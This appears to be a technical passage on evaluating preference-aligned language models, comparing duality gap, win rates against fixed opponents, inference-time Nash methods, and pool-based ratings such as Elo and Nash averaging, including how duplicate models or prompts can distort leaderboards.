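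Sampling from the reference policy works only if the samples include the responses that matter. Theorists measure this with the coverage of a policy π, which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π. Coverage equals 1 if the two policies are the same and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. If the reference policy gives A, B, C and D equally often, the policy "Always C" has a coverage of 4.

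Some authors remove part of the problem by restricting the policies over which they define the gap. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on iterative Nash policy optimisation, consider only policies with the same support as the reference policy, meaning that they assign non-zero probability to the same responses. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which extends the preference game to image generators, offers the same restriction as an example. This restriction excludes responses that the reference policy can never give, but not those too rare to appear in any practical sample.

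Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, prove how coverage and the judge's accuracy together limit the gap. They start with a model whose weights they can't change, so they improve its answers by choosing among samples. Their first method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses to a prompt and asks a preference model P̂ to compare every pair. It then finds the probabilities π(y_j) that maximise v, subject to

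Σ_j π(y_j) · P̂(y_j ≻ y_i) ≥ v for every candidate y_i.

Here v is the policy's worst-case win rate within the pool. The problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The model's answer is a random draw from the resulting distribution.

If the pool contains all four responses in our table, Best-of-Nash returns A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, which is the Nash policy. If C is missing, it always returns A, because A beats both B and D. Its gap within the pool is then 0, but its actual gap is 0.4.

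The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates. It starts with equal probabilities for all candidates. In each round, it computes every candidate's win rate r against the current policy, multiplies the candidate's probability in an auxiliary policy by exp(r/β), and rescales. It then computes the next round's policy with a second update, which starts from the new auxiliary policy and uses the same win rates. The method outputs the average policy over all rounds, which requires storing only 64 probabilities instead of many copies of a language model. Both methods need the same number of comparisons, but the updates scale better than the linear program as N grows.

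The main theorem concerns a single prompt. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the preference model over pairs of responses from the reference policy. Let C be the universal coverage, the largest coverage of any policy. A policy that always gives the reference policy's rarest response has the largest coverage, so C is 1 divided by that response's probability. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC if N is at least 4 · log(2/ε) · C. The bound for Nash Mirror Descent is 5εC, with β = 2 and enough rounds; 89 rounds are enough when N is 64 and εC is 0.1.

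The proof for Best-of-Nash starts from the fact that, under P̂, no mixture of the sampled responses beats the output more than half the time. Replacing P̂ with the true preferences raises that win rate by at most εC. The true best response may not be in the sample, but N is large enough that a mixture of sampled responses can approximate it, changing the win rate by at most ε²C/2. The best response therefore beats the output at most 0.5 + εC + ε²C/2 of the time, which implies the bound on the gap.

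Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method that relies on P̂ can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the reference policy gives K responses equally often, and P̂ shows the first narrowly beating all the others, which tie with one another. In one world, the first response beats the second by more than P̂ indicates. In another, the second narrowly beats the first. Both worlds are equally far from P̂, so a method that relies on it can't distinguish them. The best it can do is give the first response half the time, and its duality gap is then at least εC/(2√2) in one of the two worlds. This is within a constant factor of about 8.5 of the upper bound.

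Hosseini and colleagues cite a result from Huang and colleagues that, for scalar rewards, the best achievable error grows only with the square root of the coverage of the policy one wants to match. In the preference game, the bound is instead proportional to universal coverage, because any response might beat π.

These bounds show what makes the problem hard, but they can't certify a language model. The gap never exceeds 1, so the bound of 3εC is informative only if εC is below 1/3. C is at least the number of possible responses, so the bound can be informative only with at most three possible responses if ε is 0.1, or 33 if ε is 0.01. For a 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5, C is at least 2^200, and the theorem would require more samples than anyone could draw.

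### What the Best-of-Nash experiments measured

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* proves theorems about the duality gap, but its experiments measure win rates against answers stored in datasets. Hosseini and colleagues took 100 prompts each from TLDR, which contains texts to summarise, and from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, which contain general requests. They drew 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a preference model of the same size to compare them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the chosen responses against the dataset's answers. It judged each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts disagreed, the result counted as a draw, worth half a win.

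| Dataset | One random sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

The last column shows a simpler rule that picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other 63. All three rules do much better than a random sample. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to five points, so the differences among the rules are too small to rank them.

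In 73.8% of the pools that Hosseini and colleagues checked, the response with the highest average beat every other candidate, so the simpler rule and Best-of-Nash make the same choice there. They argue that this reflects the data and doesn't make the equilibrium calculation redundant, since the simpler rule has no guarantee in the remaining pools. That is true, but the experiments don't show any benefit from the guarantee, because a win rate against one stored answer can't show whether some other response would beat the chosen one.

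Hosseini and colleagues also compared Best-of-Nash with ordinary best-of-N sampling. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same Qwen model on the same HelpSteer2 data, then used each to choose among 128 responses. Against the responses that people had preferred, the reward model's choices won 64% of the time and Best-of-Nash's won 68%, compared with 47% for a random sample. They also fine-tuned a much smaller Qwen model with Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues. This raised its win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash raised it to 50.5% without fine-tuning. Both methods used the same preference model, but Best-of-Nash needs 64 samples and 2,016 comparisons to answer each prompt.

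A follow-up could estimate the gap with few additional calls. Best-of-Nash has a gap of 0 within its own pool by construction when the preference model is the judge, so the estimate would need a different judge. On prompts where the method always gives the same response, DeepSeek would need to compare it with only the 63 other candidates, which takes 126 calls per prompt. Because DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, its verdicts are nearly deterministic, so the average gap on these prompts would be roughly the share on which it preferred at least one other candidate. Adding candidates from other models would make the test stricter.

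### Gaps measured in small games

The published measurements come from games small enough to calculate the gap exactly. Zhou and colleagues generated random preference tables by drawing each probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The tables had 10 responses for policies stored as lists of probabilities and 100 for policies represented by small neural networks. In the 10-response games with exact updates, the regularised gap of their algorithm, EGPO, fell by a roughly constant factor with each update. The plots stop at 10^-6 because of rounding error. Nash-MD's gap levelled off at a higher value, and a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD converged only when the penalty was large.

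Wang and colleagues plot the duality gap for Kuhn poker, a three-card game, to show that the last policy from standard reinforcement learning methods converges poorly. For their language models, they report scores from a safety model, win rates and benchmark results. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap of their average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, but they too evaluate their language models on benchmarks. Neither these three papers nor *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* reports a measured duality gap for a language model.

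The win rates they do report still imply lower bounds. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with six algorithms and compared the two best checkpoints from each with those from the others. The judge was another Gemma model, whose preferences they treated as the truth. For one checkpoint from each of five algorithms and for the reference policy, the lowest win rate in their results gives these bounds:

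| Policy | Lowest win rate | Gap is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 22.6% | 0.55 |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version (epoch 8) | 25.8% | 0.48 |
| Online IPO 2 (epoch 6) | 33.8% | 0.32 |
| Nash-MD (epoch 8) | 44.0% | 0.12 |
| Magnetic preference optimisation (epoch 7) | 47.9% | 0.04 |
| EGPO (epoch 5) | 50% (against itself) | 0 |

The first rows show that those policies are far from equilibrium. The lower bound of 0 for EGPO is uninformative, because every gap is at least 0 and none of the other policies was trained to beat EGPO. A search for a stronger opponent could first be tested on the reference policy, which EGPO beats about 77% of the time. If the search can't find an opponent that does as well, its failure to find one that beats EGPO would mean little.

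## Where win rates against strong responses and the duality gap disagree

When preferences contain a cycle, ranking policies by win rate against one strong opponent can exactly reverse their ranking by duality gap. An evaluator may prefer to use the win rate because searching for the best response to a policy takes a lot of computation. But with cyclic preferences, a high win rate against one strong opponent is not a reliable sign that few opponents could beat the policy.

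### What makes an opponent strong

A strong opponent is usually a highly capable model, such as GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval. It can also be the best of N samples from some model, a Nash policy, or the best response to the policy under test. Only the best response depends on the policy under test. The others count as strong because they do well against opponents in general, but they may not do well against this particular policy.

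The best response to a policy may be weak against everything else. Suppose we add a response E to the four-response table. E beats A with probability 0.8 but loses to B, C and D with probability 0.9. Nobody would choose E as a benchmark opponent, but adding it raises the duality gap of "Always A" from 0.4 to 0.6.

The strength of a best-of-N opponent depends on its scorer. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B, C and D equally often, and the scorer is the Bradley-Terry reward fitted earlier, which gives A, B and C equal scores. The best of four samples is D only if all four are D, which happens 0.4% of the time. Otherwise it is A, B or C with equal probability if ties are broken at random. "Always A" wins 50.2% of comparisons with this opponent, and this win rate doesn't reveal that C beats A 70% of the time.

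### What one win rate implies about the gap

As noted earlier, the best response to π wins at least as often as any opponent q, so

DualGap(π) ≥ 1 − 2P(π ≻ q).

The two sides are equal only when q is a best response to π, but a loss to any opponent still proves that π has a positive gap. For example, in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, single samples from the Llama model won 23.9% of comparisons with the stored UltraFeedback answers, so under the judge's preferences the model's gap on such prompts is at least about 0.52, with a standard error of up to 0.09.

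If π wins more than half the time, the right side is negative and the inequality holds trivially, because the gap is never below 0. A policy that beats q in 90% of comparisons could have a gap of 0, or a gap of 1 if some other response always beats it.

Hosseini and colleagues infer too much from wins of this kind. On the TLDR summaries, Best-of-Nash's win rate against the stored answers rose with the number of samples. They conclude that more samples bring the method closer to the Nash equilibrium, as they had predicted. But all these win rates are above half, so the lower bound they give on the duality gap is 0 throughout. Ordinary best-of-N sampling with a good reward model would also do better with more samples, whether or not it came closer to equilibrium.

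A win is more informative if q sometimes gives the best response to π. Let c be the probability that it does, and let w be the best response's win rate against π. Then q wins at least cw of its comparisons, so

w ≤ (1 − P(π ≻ q))/c.

If π wins 90% of comparisons and c is 15%, the best response's win rate w is at most 2/3 and the gap is at most 1/3. If c is 1%, the upper limit on w is 10, which is uninformative because a win rate can't exceed 1. An evaluator rarely knows c, and for long responses it may be far below 1%.

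Results on individual prompts can also prove a gap that the average conceals. The opponent in the duality gap may use q's answers on the prompts where q does well and copy π on the others, where it then wins half the time. This gives a stronger bound:

DualGap(π) ≥ E_x[max(0, 1 − 2P(π ≻ q | x))].

Suppose π wins 90% of comparisons on 60% of the prompts and 15% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 60%, which looks good, but its duality gap is at least 0.28. Estimating this bound from one or two verdicts per prompt would make it far too high, because every chance loss would count as a weakness. It is safer to divide the prompts into a few categories in advance, such as coding and creative writing, and apply the bound to each category's win rate.

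### The reversed ranking

Suppose a benchmark uses B as its opponent. B is as strong overall as A or C, since all three have the same average win probability against the other responses. The table shows how the example policies do against B, C and the Nash policy, which outputs A, B and C equally often.

| Policy | Win rate against B | Against C | Against the Nash policy | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
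| Always A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A or B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A, B or C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, C or D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

"Always A" has the highest win rate against B, followed by "A or B" and then "A, B or C". Ranking them by duality gap reverses this order. A developer who chose a policy by its win rate against B would release "Always A", and a competitor could then win 70% of comparisons by always giving C.

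Better data would not change this result. The win rates in the table are exact, and each one correctly describes how the policy does against its opponent. The mistake would be to treat the score against B as evidence about C. With C as its opponent, the benchmark would have ranked "Always A" last. (The rankings that Xu, Ruis and colleagues computed with 20 different baselines also changed with the baseline, though that can happen without a cycle.)

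*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about game-playing programs, warning that tests against fixed baselines can reward agents that exploit one opponent's quirks but are easy for others to exploit. It therefore computes an exact best response to each agent and averages that opponent's gain over the players. In the preference game, this average is half the duality gap. The exact calculation is possible because the games are small enough to solve by linear programming.

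### A tie with the Nash policy

Although no opponent beats the Nash policy more than half the time, win rate against it is not a reliable measure of distance from equilibrium. A policy can tie with the Nash policy without being at equilibrium: "Always A" scores exactly 0.5 against it but has a duality gap of 0.4.

This happens whenever the Nash policy mixes several responses. No single response beats the Nash policy more than half the time, and the Nash policy wins exactly half its comparisons with itself. Its win rate against itself is the average of its responses' win rates against it, and since none of those can exceed 0.5, each must equal 0.5. Any policy that uses only those responses therefore also ties with the Nash policy, whatever their proportions.

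The score against the Nash policy therefore shows whether a policy gives responses that do badly against the equilibrium, but not whether it mixes the good ones correctly. The even mix of all four responses scores 0.4 because it includes D. This is lower than the score of "Always A", although the even mix's duality gap is half that of "Always A". Munos and colleagues define a policy as winning against another if it is preferred at least half the time, and by that definition "Always A" wins against the Nash policy.

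Regret is the amount by which a chosen response or policy falls short of the best available. It has the same problem if the score against a Nash policy defines what is best. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies how quickly a learner can identify the best response from comparisons. The main results assume Bradley-Terry or its extension to choices among more than two responses, so the best response is the one with the highest reward. An appendix extends the analysis to general preferences by scoring each response by its probability of beating the regularised Nash policy. Regret is then the highest score minus the score of the response the learner chose.

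Kang proves that the probability of choosing a response with any regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the learner fits the data exactly and that the true preference function is one of a finite list of candidates. But a response with zero regret can still lose often to another response. Suppose the reference policy gives our four responses equally often and τ is 0.1. A, B and C then each beat the regularised Nash policy with probability 0.502, and D beats it with probability 0.102. A learner that always chooses A has zero regret but loses to C 70% of the time.

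A tie is conclusive only if the score includes the regularised game's penalties. A policy's payoff against the regularised Nash policy falls short of one half by τ · KL(π ‖ π*_τ), so only the regularised Nash policy gets exactly one half. With τ = 0.1, "Always A" gets a payoff of 0.39, but its win rate is slightly above one half, so the whole shortfall comes from the penalties. At τ = 0.01, the shortfall is only 0.011, which would be hard to distinguish from a tie, even though the plain gap of "Always A" is still 0.4.

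### What strong opponents are good for

Using a strong opponent still has practical advantages. Judging 100 prompts in both orders takes 200 calls, while the pool search described earlier takes 320,000. Stored responses also make the test repeatable, whereas a best response found by search or training may depend on the random seed and the compute budget.

The opponent may also be a real competitor. A company deciding whether to replace its current model wants to know how often users would prefer the new one. The win rate against the current model measures this directly, even if some third model would beat both.

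Strong opponents also expose weaknesses that weak ones miss. In the earlier comparison, C exposed the weakness of "Always A" and D did not. If an opponent is too strong, though, its wins no longer help to distinguish policies. Under Bradley-Terry, suppose a policy has the same reward lead over the opponent on every prompt and wins with probability p. Increasing the lead by a small amount δ raises the win rate by about δ · p(1 − p), while the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p). The number of comparisons needed to detect the increase is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It is about five times as large at a win rate of 5% or 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as large at 1% or 99%.

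Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this loss of resolution on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts. They compared 22 models, using each in turn as the opponent for the others. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts. If the judge had recorded only wins, ties and losses, those prompts could not have distinguished the other models.

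The judge also recorded whether each win was slight or clear, which recovered some information. With o3 as the opponent, two models received different verdicts on 45% of prompts on average, compared with 61% with o3 Mini. If one model gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That requires about 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the opponent and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

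The choice of opponent also affected the final rankings. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the ranking from each opponent with one based on all pairs of models. The Kendall correlation was 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the opponent and 0.818 with o3. They recommend mediocre opponents for leaderboards, because opponents near the top or bottom of the ranking separate the other models poorly.

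This advice applies to ranking policies, not to proving that one has a large duality gap. If an opponent wins 95% of its comparisons with every policy, each policy has a gap of at least 0.9, but the win rates barely distinguish the policies. Win rates against a mediocre opponent may rank the policies well without proving anything about their gaps. An evaluator who wants both a ranking and proof of a large gap needs at least two opponents.

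### Best-of-N policies against an arbitrary opponent

Theoretical work on best-of-N sampling also considers strong opponents. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study best-of-N as the policy under test, with samples drawn from the reference policy and scored by a learned reward model. They first analyse its win rate against the reference policy, then extend the result to other opponents, citing AlpacaEval's use of GPT-4 as a practical example.

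Let ρ be any target policy that the best-of-N policy should match. Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a constant factor, the best-of-N policy's win rate against q falls short of ρ's by at most

L · N · ε · log(1/ε) + E_{y∼π_ref}[max(0, ρ(y)/π_ref(y) − M)], where M = N/log(1/ε).

Here ε measures how often the learned reward and the true reward disagree about which of two responses from the reference policy is better. L is an upper limit on q(y)/π_ref(y), the ratio of a response's probability under the opponent to its probability under the reference policy.

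Increasing N shrinks the second term, because a larger sample is more likely to contain the rare responses that the target policy favours. But it also increases the first term, because the best-of-N policy more often picks responses whose learned reward is too high. This is reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect reward lowers true quality. Sriraman and Block also analyse a variant that returns a random response from the top 1/M of the sample. With M fixed, increasing N doesn't increase reward hacking in this variant.

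The factor L appears because ε is defined for pairs in which both responses come from the reference policy. Best-of-N produces any response at most N times as often as the reference policy does, and q produces it at most L times as often. The learned reward can therefore be up to NL times as likely to misjudge a pair with one response from each as a pair from the reference policy.

Ignoring the constant factor, with ε = 0.001 and N = 16, the first term is 0.11 if the opponent is the reference policy (L = 1). If the opponent is the best of four samples from the reference policy, L is at most 4, so the term is at most 0.44. Once L exceeds about 9, the term exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative, because win rates can't differ by more than 1.

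A separate, more capable model is unlikely to meet this condition with a small L. In the earlier example of a 200-token response, where each token is only 5% more likely, L would be at least 17,000. If the opponent can give a response that the reference policy never gives, the condition fails for any L. The theorem is therefore more informative about opponents close to the reference policy than about GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Sriraman and Block leave open whether the bound has to depend on L.

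The theorem also assumes that each response has a true reward and that the one with the higher reward always wins. Sriraman and Block themselves question whether such a reward exists when people only compare pairs. Their result uses only the order of the rewards, not their sizes, so it doesn't require Bradley-Terry, but any such order rules out preference cycles.

The proof depends on responses having a fixed order, so that the top-ranked one in a sample does at least as well as the others against every opponent. In our table, if the sample contains A, B and C, the best choice is A against B but C against A. Ranking by a single score can't produce both choices, so the theorem does not extend to general preferences.

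Even without cycles, a policy can have a high win rate and a large duality gap. Suppose the learned reward is perfect, only identical responses tie, and the reference policy gives the top-ranked response once in a million attempts. The best of 64 samples beats the reference policy about 98.5% of the time. But an opponent that always gives the top-ranked response beats any policy except when that policy gives it too. A policy's duality gap is therefore the probability that it doesn't give the top-ranked response, which falls only from 0.999999 for the reference policy to 0.99994 for the best-of-64 policy.

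### Whether the win-rate theorem rules out the gap

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem allows only win rates and their transformed versions, but this doesn't necessarily settle which measure is right. The theorem excludes the duality gap because the gap fails its averaging condition. "Always A", "Always B" and "Always C" each have a gap of 0.4, so the condition requires an even mixture of the three to score 0.4 as well, but the mixture's gap is 0.

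The duality gap of a mixture of policies is never larger than the average gap of its components. This is because any single opponent's win rate against the mixture is the average of its win rates against the components, and the best response to each component does at least as well against that component as that opponent does.

The theorem covers scores computed against an opponent chosen in advance, whereas the duality gap lets the opponent depend on the policy. Once we have found the best response to π, its win rate against π is an ordinary win rate and meets all the theorem's conditions for that opponent. The conditions fail only when we compare policies whose best responses differ. The theorem therefore shows that the gap is not a fixed-opponent score, but it does not show that evaluators should use only fixed-opponent scores.

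Zhang and Ranganath also consider games in which the opponent optimises its own win rate, and they count Nash learning from human feedback among the methods that optimise win rate. But they question whether the game should use plain preference probabilities. If each player instead maximises its average log probability of winning, the payoffs no longer sum to a constant.

The disagreement is about the averaging condition, which implies that a mixture can never score higher against a fixed opponent than the best of its components. So no choice of opponent can make "A, B or C" score higher than all three policies that always give one of those responses. Munos and colleagues think such a mixture can be better. In their example with three groups of people, they argue that the Nash policy reflects the diversity of preferences better than a policy that always gives one response. Anyone who agrees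 and wants the score to show it has to reject the averaging condition, or at least not apply it to mixtures of policies.

### Average performance or a guarantee

Measuring win rate against a fixed opponent makes the most sense when the evaluator knows how likely the policy is to face each opponent. Suppose it will face B with probability β and C otherwise. "Always A" then wins 0.3 + 0.4β of its comparisons on average, while "A, B or C" wins half. If β is above 0.5, "Always A" is the better choice, and its duality gap doesn't matter as long as β doesn't depend on which policy the developer releases.

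A worst-case measure may also be too pessimistic. The best response can differ for every prompt, and there may be no existing model that gives them all. Users who compare two products are not looking for the one answer that would beat the policy under test. As the best-of-64 example shows, the gap can stay close to 1 after a large improvement because of one response that hardly any model would give.

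The case for the duality gap is strongest when opponents can react. A competitor who can sample from "Always A" can train a model to give C, which makes β 0, whatever value the developer expected. A developer who reports a win rate can also choose an opponent that makes the policy look good, such as B for "Always A". The gap removes this choice if the set of allowed opponents is fixed. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes the aim of the two-player preference game as finding a policy that minimises the duality gap.

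Evaluators can report both win rates and the duality gap. *NashPG* (2025), which trains policies for two-player games, does this for games too large to solve exactly. At each checkpoint, it trains an opponent from scratch against the fixed policy to approximate the best response, and it also runs head-to-head matches between the trained policies. Evaluators of language models could likewise report a win rate against a named competitor and use a trained opponent to give a lower bound on the gap.

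The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Measure | Result for "Always A" |
|---|---|---|
| How often would the judge prefer this policy to a particular model? | Win rate against that model | 0.7 if the model always gives B, 0.3 if it always gives C |
| How does the policy compare with the best of several samples from the reference policy? | Win rate against best-of-N, with N and the scorer stated | 0.502 for the best of four in the example above |
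| Does the policy give responses that lose to the equilibrium? | Win rate against a Nash policy | 0.5, so it does not |
| How badly could the policy lose to an opponent chosen to beat it? | Duality gap | 0.4, or a worst-case win rate of 0.3 |

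## Scoring a policy against a pool of models

When searching for the best response is impractical, an evaluator can still compare several models with one another. This takes much less work and doesn't depend on a single opponent. But there are several ways to turn the results into a score, and they can rank different models first.

### The round-robin table

To build a round-robin table:

1. Collect one response from each of M models to each of n prompts.
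2. For every pair of models, have the judge compare their responses to each prompt in both orders, counting ties as one half.
3. Average over the prompts, and enter the win rate of model i against model j in row i and column j.

This takes M(M − 1)n judge calls. Ten models and 100 prompts need 9,000, compared with 320,000 for the earlier pool search, which scores only one policy. Suppose four policies produce this table:

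| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| **2** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| **3** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| **4** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The Borda score is a policy's mean win rate against the others. The Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats more than half the time, with a tie counting as half. The lowest win rate is the policy's win rate against the opponent it beats least often.

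The fourth score treats the table as a game in which each player picks a policy from the pool. The equilibrium is a mixture of policies that no policy in the pool beats more than half the time. A policy's equilibrium weight is its share of this mixture, and its equilibrium payoff is its win rate against the mixture.

Policies 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, so each one's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Policy 2 scores 0.3 above even against policy 3, policy 3 scores 0.2 above even against policy 1, and policy 1 scores 0.1 above even against policy 2. Policies 1, 2 and 3 therefore get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Policy 4 wins only a third of its comparisons with this mixture, so it gets no weight.

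| Policy | Mean win rate | Opponents beaten | Lowest win rate | Equilibrium weight | Equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.517 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 |

Policy 3 has the highest mean win rate because it beats policy 4 by a wide margin. Policy 2 has the highest minimum win rate, and policy 1 has the largest weight. All three beat the same number of opponents.

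The mean win rate is the right score if the policy will face an opponent drawn at random from the pool. The lowest win rate is the worst-case win rate restricted to the pool. The gap within the pool is 1 minus twice the lowest win rate, or 0 if the policy loses to no model in the pool. It is 0.4 for policy 1, 0.2 for policy 2 and 0.6 for policy 3.

The lowest win rate is also the score most affected by noise. If a policy's true win rate is 50% against each of 13 opponents, and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the lowest measured win rate will be about 46% on average. As in the search for a best response, the remedy is to measure the win rate against the selected opponent again on new prompts.

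Equilibrium weight is a poor measure of quality. Policy 1 has the largest weight because policy 2 beats policy 3 by a wide margin, a comparison that doesn't involve policy 1. A policy's payoff against the equilibrium mixture is a better score, but it is the same for every policy with positive weight, just as "Always A" tied with the Nash policy in the four-response table.

### Copies of a model

Suppose a developer enters copies of policy 2 under other names. Each copy has the same results as the original and ties with it. The mean win rates become:

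| Copies added | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.617 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.563 | 0.513 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.558 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.367 |

One copy moves policy 3 from first to third, and three copies put policy 1 first, even though none of the policies has changed. Copies also distort the number of opponents beaten, since policy 1 gains a win with every copy.

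Adding copies of policy 2 leaves the equilibrium payoffs at 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33, because the copies can split its weight of one third in any proportion without changing how the mixture plays. The lowest win rates don't change either, so resistance to copies is no reason to prefer the equilibrium payoff to the lowest win rate. However, a policy's lowest win rate can come from an opponent that loses to every other policy, while its equilibrium payoff depends only on opponents with weight in the equilibrium mixture.

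The number of times a policy appears in a pool seldom reflects how often users would choose between it and the policy being scored. Counting policy 2 four times in the mean would be correct if users were four times as likely to face that choice with policy 2 as with a policy that appears once.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings of models

Leaderboards usually fit one rating per model to the table, using Bradley-Terry or the closely related Elo system. This reintroduces the scalar assumption, for models instead of responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues fit ratings of this kind at the end of their AlpacaEval tournament.

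As with responses, the fit reproduces mean win rates if every pair meets equally often, so it ranks the models in the same order as the Borda score. In our table, the fit predicts that policy 3 beats policy 2 in 53% of comparisons, but policy 3 actually wins 20%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar failure among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network version always beat Zen, which beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong likely winner in two of the three pairings. Adding a two-number vector to each program's rating, which lets Elo represent a cycle, corrected both predictions.

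Like the mean itself, ratings based on it can change when copies of a model are added to the pool. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using more than 100,000 votes on 55 models from the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena). For each model, they added ten copies of whichever competitor helped it most, assuming that the copies would get the same results as the original. Most models rose by one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

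One defence is to give more weight to wins by models that do well head to head. This cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average rise, from 2.74 to 2.81. The ranking therefore still depends on copies.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the equilibrium payoff as a general rating and called it Nash averaging. They use the log-odds of winning as payoffs instead of win rates. In our table, using log-odds changes the weights slightly, to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The first three policies score 0 and policy 4 scores −0.84. A model that wins every comparison with another has infinite log-odds, so an evaluator would have to cap such results or use win rates.

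Any mixture of options that tie with each other and beat everything else is an equilibrium, and the choice of mixture can affect the scores. If a third policy wins 40% of its comparisons with one of two tied leaders and 10% with the other, its payoff could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4. Nash averaging chooses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads its weight most evenly and gives the third policy 0.25. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains that this equilibrium is unique because any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and a strictly concave function such as entropy therefore has a single maximum on the set of equilibria.

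The scores can jump when a result is close to a tie. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, the first player beats the second about 82% of the time, the second beats the third equally often, and the first and third are almost even. If the third has a tiny edge over the first, all three players score 0. If the first has the edge instead, it gets all the weight and the second player's score drops to −1.5, which corresponds to winning 18% of the time. A few verdicts between the first and third players can therefore move the second from a tie for first to far behind. An evaluator can check for this by resampling the prompts and recomputing the whole table each time.

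Balduzzi and colleagues argue that Nash averaging can only benefit from a larger pool, apart from the extra computation. This is true when the added models are copies of existing ones or are too weak to enter the equilibrium. But a new model that beats the current leaders can change every score, as it should if the aim is to find policies that are hard to beat.

### Copies of a prompt

Prompts can be redundant too. Fleisig and colleagues added votes on Hungarian prompts, up to about 10% of the total, and Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th. Nash averaging over models doesn't correct for redundant prompts, because each win rate in the table is already an average over the prompts.

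*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of prompt part of the game. The prompt player picks a prompt, the "king" picks a model, and the "rebel" picks a model to oppose it. The king's payoff runs from −1 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win. The prompt player's payoff is the absolute value of the king's, which rewards prompts that separate the two models. The rebel gets the negative of the king's payoff, or −1 if it picks the same model as the king.

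A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king always chose that model and the other players kept to the equilibrium. The best possible rating is 0.

With three players, the payoffs no longer sum to a constant, and choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy no longer protects against copies. The method starts with the players choosing almost at random and follows the equilibrium as the randomness shrinks. An ordinary random start would favour any option with many copies, so Liu, Gemp and colleagues define an entropy that measures how similar two options' payoffs are and treats identical options as one.

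The equilibrium ratings were tested on 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v0.1, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first, and the paper acknowledges that it may have favoured its own answers. Copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly were then added. With 250 copies, its Elo ranking had fallen substantially, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500. When ordinary entropy was used instead, the equilibrium ratings did change with the copies.

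The method is designed to ignore exact copies, so this result mainly confirms that the calculation works on real data. It doesn't show that the ratings predict what users want. If many people ask for help with spreadsheets, their similar prompts are evidence of demand, and a rating that merges them discards that evidence. Zhang and Ranganath's averaging condition instead requires each prompt to count in proportion to how often it occurs. The equilibrium rating makes more sense when the prompts come from people who may be trying to influence the ranking.

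### Pairwise results for summarisation

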